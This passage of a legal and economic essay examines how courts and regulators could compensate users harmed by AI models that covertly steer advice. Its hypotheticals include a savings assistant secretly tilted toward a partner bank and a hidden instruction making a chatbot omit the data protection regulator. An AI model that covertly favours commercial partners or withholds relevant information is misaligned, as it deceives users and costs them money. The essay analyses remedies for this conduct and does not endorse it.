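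Green and colleagues reported in 2011 that no court had apportioned damages by the probability of causation in toxic-substance cases, although Richard Posner, a prominent American judge, had argued for such awards. Courts and legislatures have, however, used several related methods when ordinary proof of causation fails.

### Agent Orange and Sindell

The closest thing to a large-scale test of proportionate damages is the litigation over Agent Orange, a dioxin-contaminated herbicide that American forces sprayed during the Vietnam War. Veterans who blamed it for cancers and other illnesses sued the manufacturers, who settled in 1984 for $180 million. Judge Jack Weinstein, who supervised the case, thought that no individual veteran could prove what had caused his illness, and he discussed proportionate liability to the whole class as a solution. The settlement fund eventually paid an average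 of about $3,800 to some 52,000 disabled veterans and survivors of veterans who had died, without requiring proof of causation. But Weinstein dismissed the claims of veterans who had left the class to sue alone, because they could not prove that Agent Orange had made them ill.

The case shows that a court can run such a scheme, but it is weak support for imposing one. The companies agreed to pay, so no appeal court had to decide whether the law required it. It was also uncertain whether Agent Orange had caused the veterans' illnesses at all, whereas in the savings example a holdout would leave no real doubt that the assistant had diverted savers.

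Lawyers often mention *market-share liability* in the same discussion, but it addresses cases where the victim is known and the company that caused the harm is not. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman had developed tumours that she attributed to DES, a drug her mother took during pregnancy. Many companies had made identical versions, and she could not find out which one her mother had used. The California Supreme Court allowed her to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market, and made each liable in proportion to its own share. The savers already know which company tilted its answers, so dividing liability by market share would not help them.

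### Loss of chance

A court can also treat the lost chance of a better outcome as an injury in itself. In *Herskovits v. Group Health Cooperative* (1983), a late diagnosis had reduced a man's chance of surviving lung cancer from 39% to 25%. He would probably have died even with a prompt diagnosis, so a claim for his death would normally have failed, but Washington's Supreme Court let it proceed. In 2008, Massachusetts' highest court set out a formula that multiplies the full damages by the lost chance. Applied to *Herskovits*, where the lost chance was 14 percentage points, it would award 14% of the full damages.

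Under this formula, the defendant pays too little if only those who suffer the bad outcome can sue. Among 100 such patients, 75 would die with the delay and 61 without it. If the defendant pays 14% of full damages for each of the 75 deaths, the total equals full damages for 10.5 deaths, although the delay caused 14.

The same thing happens with the savers. Each user's chance of hearing about a bank other than the partner fell from 80% to 77%, a loss worth $1.50 (3% of $50). If only the 230,000 people whom the assistant sent to the partner could claim, the provider would pay $345,000. If all one million users could claim, since all received a tilted answer, it would pay the correct $1.5 million. Letting all users claim seems the better way to apply the doctrine to steering. It also avoids asking what the assistant would otherwise have told any one person, because each user lost the three percentage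 points when she asked.

English law is less generous to patients, but it has long compensated people for the lost chance of a financial gain. In *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), an actress missed the final stage of a competition because the organiser failed to notify her properly. Fifty finalists were competing for twelve theatrical engagements, and she received £100 although nobody could know whether she would have won one. It is unclear whether a better answer from an AI assistant would count as a chance of this kind.

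### Presumed causation and proof of discrimination

Alternatively, a law can presume causation once the claimant has proved the tilt, and leave the provider to disprove it. In the savings example, claimants would probably win every case, because the provider can't tell which users were diverted any better than the users can. The provider would then owe $50 to each of the 230,000 recipients, or $11.5 million, more than seven times the harm.

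| Approach | Who receives money | Each person receives | Provider pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | Nobody | $0 | $0 |
| Loss of chance, paid to those sent to the partner | 230,000 people | $1.50 | $345,000 |
| Loss of chance, paid to everyone who asked | 1,000,000 people | $1.50 | $1.5 million |
| Proportionate damages | 230,000 people | $6.52 | $1.5 million |
| Presumed causation | 230,000 people | $50 | $11.5 million |

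A presumption is easier to justify when the provider is responsible for the lack of evidence. If it deleted the old model after learning of an investigation, a court could reasonably resolve the uncertainty against it. Otherwise, the main argument for making a provider pay more than the harm it caused is that most tilts go undetected. That is a reason for larger penalties, but not for treating 230,000 people as if they had lost money.

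American employment law already lets workers use group statistics to help prove that a hiring test causes harm. Under the *disparate-impact* rule, they can challenge a test by showing that it excludes one racial group much more often than another. The employer must then show that the test is necessary for the job. In April 2025, President Trump directed federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but his order could not repeal the employment rule, which is set by statute.

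Statistics can prove that an employer discriminated without showing which applicants it would otherwise have hired. Some courts have handled this by dividing the money. In *Dougherty v. Barry* (1989), eight firefighters had missed out on two promotions because of discrimination. A federal appeals court rejected an award that treated each of them as if he would have been promoted, and held that the eight should share the value of the two promotions. The savers need a remedy very close to this, but discrimination law protects people from unequal treatment on grounds such as race and sex, and the savings assistant may have skewed its advice to everyone in the same way.

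### Omissions add another link

An omission can be easier to attribute than a small tilt, at least initially. In the earlier example of a user who has lost her phone, a hidden instruction reduced the share of answers mentioning the data protection authority from 60% to 5%. The share omitting it therefore rose from 40% to 95%, a relative risk of about 2.4. If a user's answer didn't mention the authority, there is a 58% chance that the instruction was the cause, which exceeds the usual threshold.

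She then has to show that the information would have made a difference. If half of such users would have complained after learning about the authority, the probability that the instruction prevented her complaint is about 29%. If only half of those complaints would have led to an earlier deletion, the probability that the instruction delayed deletion in her case is around 14%. This treats the steps as independent, which they may not be. A court that requires a probability above 50% for the whole chain would reject her claim, although the instruction clearly delayed deletion for some users.

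### Can statistics alone make someone liable?

Lawyers and philosophers have long doubted that a bare probability should decide a case. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, where only 499 had paid. The organisers sue a spectator picked at random. With no other evidence, there is a 50.1% chance that he did not pay, so the organisers seem to have proved their case. By the same reasoning, they could win against all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who paid.

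In a similar puzzle, a bus injures someone at night and the only evidence is that the Blue Bus Company runs 80% of the buses in town. Most people feel this is not enough to hold the company liable. The puzzle is based on *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), in which Massachusetts' highest court refused to let a case go to a jury on little more than the fact that the defendant was the only company licensed to run buses on that street.

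One explanation for this reluctance is that the statistical evidence doesn't depend on what the defendant did. The 80% figure would be the same if a red bus had caused the accident, but an eyewitness would probably not have reported a blue bus if a red one had passed. Eyewitness evidence may therefore be a better basis for a verdict than a statistic, even when the statistic is more reliable.

This objection is weak against the provider in the savings example. The holdout measures the provider's own assistant and would have shown no gap if the provider had not tilted the assistant. The spectator at the rodeo may be innocent, but nobody doubts that the provider's assistant diverted savers. The uncertainty is about who should receive the money. A mistake would give someone an undeserved $6.52, which is much less serious than making an honest spectator pay twice.

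The incentives also differ. If Blue Bus lost every case without an eyewitness, it would pay for its rivals' accidents, and they would have less reason to drive carefully. Proportionate damages make the savings provider pay only for the harm it caused. The existing rule creates worse incentives, since a provider pays nothing for any tilt below a doubling.

A more difficult objection is that private law exists to make wrongdoers repair the losses of the people they wronged. Paying 200,000 people who lost nothing doesn't do that, and looks more like a fine paid to customers. That is a fair description of part of the payment, but paying no one would serve the purpose of private law even less well, because all 30,000 victims would go uncompensated.

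American procedure presents a more practical obstacle. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected a plan to decide a sample of employees' discrimination claims and apply the results to the rest. According to *Artificially Intelligent Class Actions*, the court called this "Trial by Formula" and held that it violated the rules on class actions and the company's right to due process. In *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), the court accepted statistical averages in a dispute over unpaid working time, but largely because each worker could have relied on them if he had sued alone. A saver who sued alone with a 13% probability would lose. Proportionate damages therefore probably need legislation in the United States, apart from the question of whether savers could form a class at all.

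Choosing a rule would still involve a trade-off. *Problems with Probability* (Casey and Niblett, 2025) considers judges who use AI to predict how disputes will end, and concludes that no method of turning a probability into a yes-or-no decision is obviously correct. Proportionate damages avoid that conversion when the remedy is money, because a court can divide money. They can't help a judge decide whether to ban a product or declare an election void.

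### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they were not at fault. It covers software, including AI systems that people use online. Under a correction published in May 2026, it applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still governs earlier ones. An update that substantially modifies an existing assistant can bring it under the new rules, but it is unclear how many routine model updates would qualify.

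Each country must write the directive into its own law by 9 December. Nicolas (2026) told German readers in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* to expect the rules for apps, software and AI to apply from that day. Austria is late. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that the government had not yet sent parliament a bill. Austrian claimants may have to wait, because a directive normally binds private companies only through national law.

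The directive's rules on evidence would suit steering cases very well:

| Rule | What the claimant must show | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure (Article 9) | Enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible | The company must hand over relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets |
| Refusal to disclose (Article 10(2)) | That the company withheld evidence it had to disclose | The court presumes that the product was defective |
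| Typical damage (Article 10(3)) | A defect, and damage of a kind that typically results from it | The court presumes that the defect caused the damage |
| Excessive difficulty (Article 10(4)) | That proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and that a defect or causal link is likely | The court presumes the defect, the causal link or both |

The company can rebut each presumption. The preamble published by the Council of the EU lists machine learning as an example of technical complexity, and it does not require a claimant to explain how an AI system works in order to show that her task is excessively difficult. The company may also have to compile evidence it already holds into new documents. In a steering case, that could mean a table of recommendations before and after the partnership began.

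But the savers cannot use any of this. Article 6 limits compensation to death and personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Under the preamble, "pure economic loss, privacy infringements or discrimination" do not trigger liability by themselves. Losing $50 because of a poor savings account is pure economic loss, as is the mortgage borrowers' $10,000. The user whom WhatsApp's chatbot did not tell about the regulator complains that the company kept her data too long, which is almost the opposite of data loss.

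ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI agents that act on customers' behalf. A company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if the agent loses the customer's money. ActuIA contrasts this with JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes.

Some steering and omissions do cause physical harm. Imagine an assistant that systematically fails to warn people that a popular supplement is dangerous with their medication, and that 230 of them go to hospital when 200 would have gone anyway. The directive covers this kind of damage. But the company might argue that the defect lies in the advice, and that information is not a product under the directive. In 2021, the EU's top court held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it had wrongly told readers to leave grated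 horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. An assistant is different, since the directive expressly covers AI systems and the software generates the advice as it runs, but the courts have yet to settle when an assistant's advice counts as information and when it counts as part of the product.

Causation would be difficult to prove even then. A patient could argue that her hospital treatment is the kind of harm typically consistent with a missing warning, which would create a presumption in her favour. The company could use the same figures to show that 87% of the patients would have gone to hospital anyway. Under the excessive-difficulty rule, she would have to show that the omission was a likely cause, which would be hard with a probability of 13%. The directive makes individual causation easier to prove, but it doesn't set out how a court should compensate a group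 in which only some members have a valid claim.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

A second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, might have covered financial losses. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for fault-based claims and left national law to determine which kinds of damage could be compensated. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* summarises its main features, which included court orders for evidence and a presumption of causation under certain conditions. The presumption would have linked the company's fault to the AI system's output. The saver cannot prove that link because she knows that the partner's loans or accounts cost her money, but not that the tilt produced her recommendation.

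Even so, she might not have qualified. The proposal required that the fault be reasonably likely to have influenced the output. A judge could say that a hidden instruction influences every answer written under it, or could point to the 13% and say that the instruction probably changed nothing in her answer. National law would also have had to allow her to recover a purely financial loss.

In February 2025, the European Commission announced that it planned to drop the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states (Verfassungsblog, *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025). It formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025 (European Commission, *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals*, 2025).

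The dispute returned to the European Parliament in October 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members called for a new liability law, while the centre-right replied that the AI Act was enough. The Act lets authorities fine companies but gives the savers no claim for their $50. Recent break-ins by AI agents have driven much of the debate. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a Socialist member of the Parliament, discuss gaps in the rules, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the AI supply chain. A new law could address these problems and still leave the savers without a remedy. To help them, it would also have to cover financial loss and let courts award damages for harm proved only across a group.

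## Who can bring the case

Even if the law awarded damages for harm proved across a group, somebody would have to bring the claim. No saver will hire a lawyer to recover $6.52, or even $50. A class of users, an approved consumer body or a public authority could act for all the savers.

| Claimant | What it must show | Who pays for the case | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class of users (United States) | That shared questions outweigh individual ones, and that the provider caused a concrete injury to each person who is to receive damages | The class's lawyers, who usually take a share of the award if they win | Class members, after legal fees |
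| Approved consumer body (EU) | A breach of a listed EU law that harms or may harm consumers collectively and, for compensation, their losses | The body and its funders, though the loser normally pays the winner's costs | Consumers, if the court orders compensation |
| Public authority | A breach of a law it enforces, often without an identified victim | Taxpayers | The treasury for penalties, users for refunds |

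### One model, a million different conversations

In an American class action, one or a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Members of a class seeking damages are normally included unless they opt out, so the case can cover savers who have never heard of the tilt. But a judge must first certify the class. Among other things, the members must share an important question that has the same answer for all of them, and the shared questions must outweigh those specific to individual members.

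Legal scholars who study AI class actions describe two opposing effects. The first is that a company's conduct becomes more uniform when one model replaces many human decision-makers. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*, about 1.5 million women wanted to sue together over pay and promotions. The Supreme Court refused to let them, largely because thousands of local managers had made the decisions and the women could not show a common reason for them. If a single algorithm had made the decisions, an expert could have tested it once for everybody.

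Personalisation can make a class action harder to certify. Unlike a web page that shows every visitor the same text, a chatbot writes a different answer for each user and may recommend different banks to two savers in identical circumstances. If the claim depends on what the assistant told each person, a judge may refuse to certify the class on the grounds that the court would have to read 230,000 conversations.

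Much therefore depends on what the lawyers choose to challenge. *Anthropic Lied About Pricier Plans, Claude Max Users Say* (Konnath, 2026) reports a proposed class action filed in June over the advertised usage limits of Anthropic's more expensive subscriptions. Those customers complain about one marketing claim, so their conversations with Claude hardly matter. The savers' lawyers would do best to challenge the hidden instruction or a promise of impartial advice, because these were the same for everyone.

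The case also has to pay enough for a lawyer to take it. If the court awarded the full $1.5 million and the lawyers received a quarter, they would earn $375,000. The experts needed to test the model and argue about the baseline could easily cost more than that. The mortgage borrowers, who lost $10,000 each, would find a lawyer much more easily.

### Liability for developers and for exposure

Legislators could make such claims easier to combine by making a model's developer liable. Decisions early in an AI system's development tend to affect everyone in the same way. Suppose a model comes out of training with a preference for one bank, and 300 financial websites build savings assistants on it. Each assistant has its own instructions and customers, so suing all the websites could require 300 separate cases. In a single case against the developer, a court could decide whether the developer should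 have found and corrected the preference.

Copyright disputes show the same difference. Whether a company trained its model on a set of books is a similar question for every author and may be answerable from the training records, but whether the model's output copies a book has to be decided separately for each one.

Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, required developers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by certain systems, but only the state attorney general could enforce this. Placing liability on the developer could also make it pay for something it didn't do and couldn't see, such as one of the 300 websites adding its own instruction to favour the bank.

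Alternatively, a law could make a company liable to everyone it exposes to an unlawful system, whatever the system did to them. One example is *Baker v. CVS*. Brendan Baker applied for a job with CVS, an American pharmacy chain, in January 2021 and took a video interview on the HireVue platform. He alleged that its AI assessed his honesty, which would make the interview an illegal lie detector test under Massachusetts law. On that theory, every applicant who took such an interview had a claim, regardless of how the software scored them or whether CVS hired them.

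CVS argued that Baker had suffered no injury, partly because his complaint concerned a missing notice about the lie detector ban. The judge disagreed. In a passage quoted by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, she found it plausible that the notice "would have primed him to view the interview more critically". Baker's case settled in July 2024, according to Jones Day's *Lie Detector Notice Requirement Spawns Suits in Massachusetts* (2024), which also notes that courts disagree about whether the statute requires an actual injury. Fisher Phillips' *When Is AI Use in Massachusetts Illegal?* reports that a federal court dismissed a similar proposed class action against JPMorgan Chase in October 2025. The theory is therefore still largely untested.

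Under an exposure law, as under the broader version of loss of chance, all one million people who asked the tilted assistant about savings could claim. The amount would be difficult to set. Paying each person $1.50 would match the harm, but Illinois's biometric privacy law, which works similarly, sets damages at $1,000 for a negligent violation. At that rate, the savings provider would owe $1 billion. A legislature would have to set a much smaller sum or cap the total.

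### TransUnion and the need for a concrete injury

Legislators have limited power to create such claims in federal courts, because the Constitution requires anyone suing there to have *standing*, which includes a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the credit agency TransUnion had wrongly marked the 8,185 members of the class as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. It had sent reports containing the alert to outside businesses about 1,853 of them, and the Supreme Court held that only those people had standing to claim damages for the alert.

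The other 6,332 had the same false alert in their files, but according to the Federalist Society's summary, the risk of future harm alone was not enough to let them sue, even though Congress had given them a right to do so. Four of the nine justices dissented, including Clarence Thomas, who argued that the violation of a person's private legal right had historically been enough to let that person go to court.

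The 770,000 savers who used the tilted assistant but did not receive the partner's name are in much the same position as those 6,332 people. Among the other 230,000 are 30,000 who each lost $50. That is certainly a concrete injury, but no record shows who they are, whereas TransUnion's records identified the 1,853. A federal judge could accept that the provider cost its users $1.5 million and still find that no individual saver had shown a right to claim any of it.

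Paying subscribers might get around this by arguing that they bought impartial advice and received something worth less, a loss they all share, but people using a free version could not make that argument. The constitutional rule also doesn't apply to state courts, which set their own requirements. Thomas predicted in his dissent that cases like this would move there.

In *TransUnion*, the Supreme Court did not decide whether every class member must show standing before a judge certifies the class. Class Defense Blog's *Supreme Court Adopts Robust View of Article III Standing Limitations in TransUnion* (2021), written by lawyers who defend companies, still predicts that the ruling will make certification much harder. The Court later took up a related question in *Labcorp v. Davis* but dismissed the case in June 2025 without answering it.

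### When an average can stand in for each member

*Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* is the savers' most helpful precedent on statistics, but it is not enough for their case. Workers at a pork plant in Iowa wanted overtime pay for time spent putting on and taking off protective gear. Tyson had not recorded this time, so an expert filmed 744 examples and calculated averages of 18 and 21 minutes, depending on the department. The Supreme Court let more than 3,000 workers rely on those averages, partly because the company should have kept the missing records.

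But the *Tyson* average was a reasonable estimate of each worker's time. Each saver lost either $50 or nothing, so none of them lost the average of $6.52. Chief Justice John Roberts raised a similar concern in *Tyson*. The jury had awarded $2.9 million as a single sum, and he doubted that the trial court could find a way to pay only the workers who had been underpaid.

*Artificially Intelligent Class Actions* reads the case law more hopefully, arguing that *Wal-Mart* allows ambitious statistical methods if they are accurate for individuals as well as in total. An AI model that predicted the outcome of each member's claim might then be acceptable. This could work if the tilt mostly affected anxious savers and the model could identify them from their conversations. It would not work if the assistant diverted savers at random, because nothing in the conversations would distinguish those it diverted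 from the rest.

### Mobley v. Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* may soon show how American courts will treat these arguments. Job applicants accuse Workday, whose software helps employers sort applications, of discriminating by race, sex, age and disability. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that a judge refused to dismiss claims against the company. Workday supplies the software but is not the employer, so the case also tests whether liability can extend to suppliers.

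Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the status of the case. In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin gave preliminary approval to a collective action on the age claims. Unlike in a class action, people have to opt in, and more than 15,000 have done so. The applicants now also want her to certify nationwide classes, which Workday says could include millions of people. On 10 November 2026, the company opposed those classes and asked her to break up the age collective. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

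Workday denies that a single system treated everyone alike. It says the three disputed features came from two companies and were trained on different data, that each employer chose its own settings, and that recruiters made the decisions. It also says there is no evidence that the features scored most of the 15,000 people. According to Workday, the applicants' expert did not analyse age because the data the company handed over does not include it.

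Workday adds that applicants describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This resembles a holdout comparison but is much weaker, because employers chose whether to use the features and the applicants who gave statements are not a random sample. Judge Lin has not ruled on any of these arguments. If she certifies the classes, the savers could cite her decision to show that one supplier's software can be a common cause despite different settings, but they would still have to establish standing.

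### Arbitration clauses

Many users have agreed not to join a class action. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) require users outside Europe to take most disputes to private arbitration, one person at a time. Users can opt out within 30 days of creating an account, but a saver who doesn't know about the tilt has little reason to. American courts generally enforce such clauses. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court upheld one in a dispute over about $30 in sales tax, although that sum was hardly worth pursuing alone.

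If at least 25 people with the same lawyers file similar claims within 90 days, the terms require the claims to be grouped into batches of up to 50. The 230,000 savers would need 4,600 batches. A full batch of claims at $6.52 each would total $326, hardly enough to pay for an hour of the arbitrator's time. The terms also allow only individual relief, so the arbitrator would probably ask each saver to show that the assistant had diverted her, which no single saver could prove.

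A user can ask a court for a *public injunction*, an order that would protect the public by stopping the tilt, but only after completing her own arbitration. Users could not force OpenAI into a class action, but the terms allow class-wide settlements, so OpenAI could choose to settle with every user at once.

The terms also limit how much users can recover and how they may rely on the services. OpenAI caps its liability at $100 or the last 12 months' fees, whichever is greater. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) set the cap at $100 or six months' fees, and also forbid users to rely on its services for advice about "financial products or services". Anthropic might therefore argue that a saver broke its terms by following the advice. The caps would not affect a $50 claim, but they could prevent a mortgage borrower from recovering most of a $10,000 claim. Both companies' terms apply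 the limits only as far as the law permits.

An arbitration clause binds a user only if she agreed to it. *Catching Up on X's TOS Formation Cases* (Goldman, 2026) describes a ruling of 22 October in a proposed class action over subscriptions to the chatbot Grok. The judge refused to send the case to arbitration because the notice about terms of service was at the bottom of the sign-up page, below the buttons, and a user who clicked "Sign up with email" had no reason to read that far. A week earlier, a New York court had enforced the terms of X, the social network, against a user who had no lawyer.

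ChatGPT's notice may have a similar weakness. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Are Your Terms of Use Enforceable?* points out that ChatGPT's home page tells people they accept the terms by sending a message, but they can send one without reading the notice. The law firm was writing about a proposed class action, filed in May 2026, that accuses OpenAI of letting outsiders collect what users typed. In earlier lawsuits over a data breach at a supplier, OpenAI asked the court to order individual arbitration. According to Alston & Bird, the plaintiffs dropped their claims before responding, so the court never decided whether the arbitration clause bound them.

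These gaps probably won't last, because a provider can make its clause much harder to challenge by adding a box that users must tick.

### Approved consumer bodies in the European Union

The EU's Representative Actions Directive, which has applied since June 2023, avoids several of these obstacles by letting *qualified entities* sue. These are mostly consumer organisations that a member state has approved. To sue in another country, an organisation must be non-profit and independent, must have worked publicly to protect consumers for at least a year, and must disclose how it is funded.

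The directive covers breaches of a long list of EU laws, and Article 110 of the AI Act added that Act to the list. A consumer body can therefore sue over breaches of the Act, such as the use of prohibited manipulative techniques. The list also includes the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which would suit the savings example better because it does not require significant harm.

A qualified entity can ask for an order to stop a practice without proving that any consumer lost money or that the company was at fault, which is a major advantage in cases of group-level harm. A consumer body with a good outside audit could ask a court to end the savings tilt. Once it had presented the evidence reasonably available to it, the court could order the provider to disclose more. Consumer bodies already use such powers against AI companies. In 2025, one from North Rhine-Westphalia asked a German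 court to stop Meta from training AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts. It lost on the merits but did not have to find an injured user first.

Compensation is harder to obtain. The court can describe the group entitled to compensation without naming each member, but the directive does not change what counts as a loss or how claimants must prove causation. In most countries, the savers' 13% would remain an obstacle. Each country also decides whether consumers must opt in. The Netherlands includes its own residents unless they opt out, while Germany requires people to register, which few savers would do for $6.52.

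Money also limits who can sue. The losing side normally pays the winner's costs, so a small charity takes a serious risk by suing a large AI company. Outside investors can fund a case, but Germany bars it if the funder would receive more than 10% of the award. In the savings example, the funder could receive at most $150,000.

### Lloyd v Google in the United Kingdom

The UK has no equivalent for ordinary consumer claims, and *Lloyd v Google* (2021) shows how limited the alternatives are under English law. Richard Lloyd, a consumer campaigner, alleged that Google had secretly tracked more than four million iPhone users in 2011 and 2012 by bypassing the privacy settings in Apple's browser. He sued on behalf of all of them without asking them to sign up, and suggested damages of £750 each, about £3 billion in total.

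English procedure allows one person to sue on behalf of others if everyone represented has "the same interest". In Lloyd v Google, Lloyd asked for a uniform sum for each user, based on the minimum harm he said they had all suffered, to avoid examining each person's case. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because the data protection law then in force required each person to show financial loss or distress, and some users might have suffered neither.

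The savers would do even worse under Lloyd's approach, because the smallest loss among the 230,000 is zero. The court also suggested that a representative could first obtain a declaration that the company broke the law, and individuals could then claim damages separately. But a declaration produces no money to repay whoever funded the case, and no saver would start a second case for $50.

Competition law is an exception. The Competition Appeal Tribunal can hear opt-out claims and award a total sum without working out each person's loss, which is close to what the savers need. But they would have to show that the partnership broke competition law, and deceiving customers does not by itself break it.

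### Suits by public authorities

American state attorneys general can avoid most of the obstacles that a class faces. Under their states' consumer protection laws, they often don't have to prove that anybody relied on a deceptive statement or lost money. They don't need class certification, and a user's agreement to arbitrate does not generally bind the state. They can also sue in their own states' courts. In *Mississippi v. AU Optronics* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a state seeking compensation for its citizens was not bringing a "mass action" that the defendants could move to federal court.

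Texas used these powers in 2024 against Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals an AI tool for summarising patients' records. The attorney general alleged that the company had probably exaggerated the tool's accuracy, and settled without identifying an injured patient. The company denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but agreed to disclose more about its products' limits. A state could also sue a provider that promised impartial savings advice, and use an audit to show that the promise was false.

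A state can ask for penalties as well as refunds. Penalties go to the state, so they don't depend on identifying the 30,000 savers who lost money, while refunds still require deciding who should receive them. But each state acts mainly for its own residents, so one with a tenth of the savers would be suing over $150,000 in losses unless other states joined it. Attorneys general are mostly elected, and an undramatic $50 loss may not interest them. A company with influence in the state might also escape attention, which is the main reason to keep private claims available.

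Federal enforcement is less useful for getting money back. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the FTC could not obtain refunds through its most direct route to court. The agency can still seek them by slower routes, in narrower circumstances. Since April 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to decide for itself that a company broke consumer law and order it to compensate customers.

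In the savings example, a state lawsuit looks like the most promising way to get money from an American provider. In Europe, a consumer body could probably stop the tilt but would struggle to win compensation.

### When a payment costs more than it is worth

Suppose a claimant wins the $1.5 million. If it costs $8 to find each of the 230,000 recipients, verify her claim and send a cheque, distribution will cost $1.84 million, more than the whole award. If the provider could credit users' accounts automatically, at a cost of 20 cents each, distribution would cost $46,000. But this would work only if the provider still knows who received the recommendation and those people still use the service.

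Asking people to claim the money leaves most of it unspent. *Consumers and Class Actions*, a 2019 study by FTC staff, found that on average about 4% of the people notified of a settlement filed a claim. At that rate, 9,200 savers would file claims. Paying each of them $6.52 would use about $60,000 and leave $1.44 million. Dividing the whole fund among them instead would give each about $163, more than three times what any saver lost.

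That money could return to the provider, as unclaimed money does under Germany's representative action law, but then the provider would keep nearly all its gains. American courts sometimes give it instead to a charity or university whose work should benefit the class. Lawyers call this *cy pres*, from an old French phrase meaning "as near as possible".

Critics say that settlements paid to outside organisations benefit everyone except the victims. In *Frank v. Gaos* (2019), Google had agreed to pay $8.5 million to settle claims that it revealed users' search terms to other websites. More than $5 million was to go to six organisations and over $2 million to the lawyers. The roughly 129 million users would get nothing and lose their right to sue over the claims. Objectors complained that Google already supported some of the recipients. The Supreme Court sent the case back for the lower courts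 to consider standing, without deciding whether the settlement was fair.

Court-ordered payments to charity also face an objection of principle. They compensate no one, so they are really fines, and legislatures usually decide when to impose fines. Some class members may even oppose the charity's work. Lawyers who receive the same fee whether the money goes to a charity or to class members also have less reason to look for those members.

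Defenders of giving settlement money to organisations instead of class members argue that paying the members directly is often worse. The $5 million in the Google case would have come to about four cents per user, before postage. In *Hughes v. Kore of Indiana* (2013), a dispute over cash machine fees in which each member stood to receive $3.57, Judge Richard Posner similarly reasoned that a foundation with $10,000 could do something to prevent further violations, while people with $3.57 each could not. The company also pays the same amount whoever receives it, so the deterrent is no weaker.

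The defence of paying a charity is unusually strong for group-level harm. If every saver received $6.52, about $1.3 million of the $1.5 million would go to people who had lost nothing, so a charity payment deprives the actual victims of only about $200,000 in total. Even so, the court should pay users first if the provider can credit their accounts cheaply, and give only the remainder to charity. It should choose an organisation with no ties to the provider, the lawyers or the judge, and could require it to spend the money on testing whether assistants favour their commercial partners.

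## Setting penalties when most violations go unnoticed

A $1.5 million judgment equals the savers' losses, but it would do little to deter a provider that expects to escape detection nine times out of ten. Such a provider would expect to pay only $150,000 on average for biasing its answers.

### Why lawsuits deter too little

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983; journal version 1984) sets out the standard economic account of when lawsuits can control a risk and when a regulator should step in. It compares the two on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether anyone will sue, and what each system costs to run.

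A companion paper, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, expresses the problem as a formula. A company facing only lawsuits chooses the spending on precautions, x, that minimises

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y),

where p(x) is the chance of causing harm after spending x, h is the size of the harm, q is the chance that somebody sues, and y is the company's assets. Society would prefer it to minimise x + p(x) × h. The company spends too little if q is below 1 or if the harm exceeds its assets.

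Victims might not sue, either because the harm is spread across many people or because they can't trace it to its source. Both reasons apply to the savers. If q, the chance that the provider has to pay for the harm, is 10%, the provider treats a $1.5 million harm as if it were $150,000, so it would refuse to spend $200,000 on a test certain to prevent it. The mortgage borrowers have larger losses but can't trace them either.

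A large provider can easily pay $1.5 million, so limited assets matter more for small companies that build assistants on another company's model. If a company with $200,000 runs a health assistant that omits a drug warning and causes $5 million of injuries, it has no more reason to be careful than if the injuries had cost $200,000. A liability cap in the terms of use has the same effect. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) discusses remedies such as requiring minimum assets or making a larger company liable for harm caused by a smaller one. For AI assistants, the larger company could be the model's developer, if it has some control over what the smaller one does.

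A regulator can require precautions in advance, whether or not anybody would sue. But it usually knows less about a company's risks than the company does, so Shavell assumes it sets one standard for all companies. For example, a compulsory 1% holdout would be too small to help with an assistant that has little traffic. In Shavell's model, it is generally best to combine a fairly light standard with liability, which gives the riskiest companies a reason to do more. But if a lawsuit is unlikely enough, liability adds nothing to regulation. Private lawsuits over steering are nearly that unlikely, so any deterrent beyond regulation will probably have to come from larger penalties.

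### Dividing the harm by the chance of liability

A provider with a probability p of paying a sanction S expects to pay p × S. For that to equal the harm h, the sanction must be

S = h ÷ p.

With a 10% chance of liability, the penalty in the savings example should be $15 million. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) traces this rule to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. Much of its modern influence comes from *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), an essay first published in 1968.

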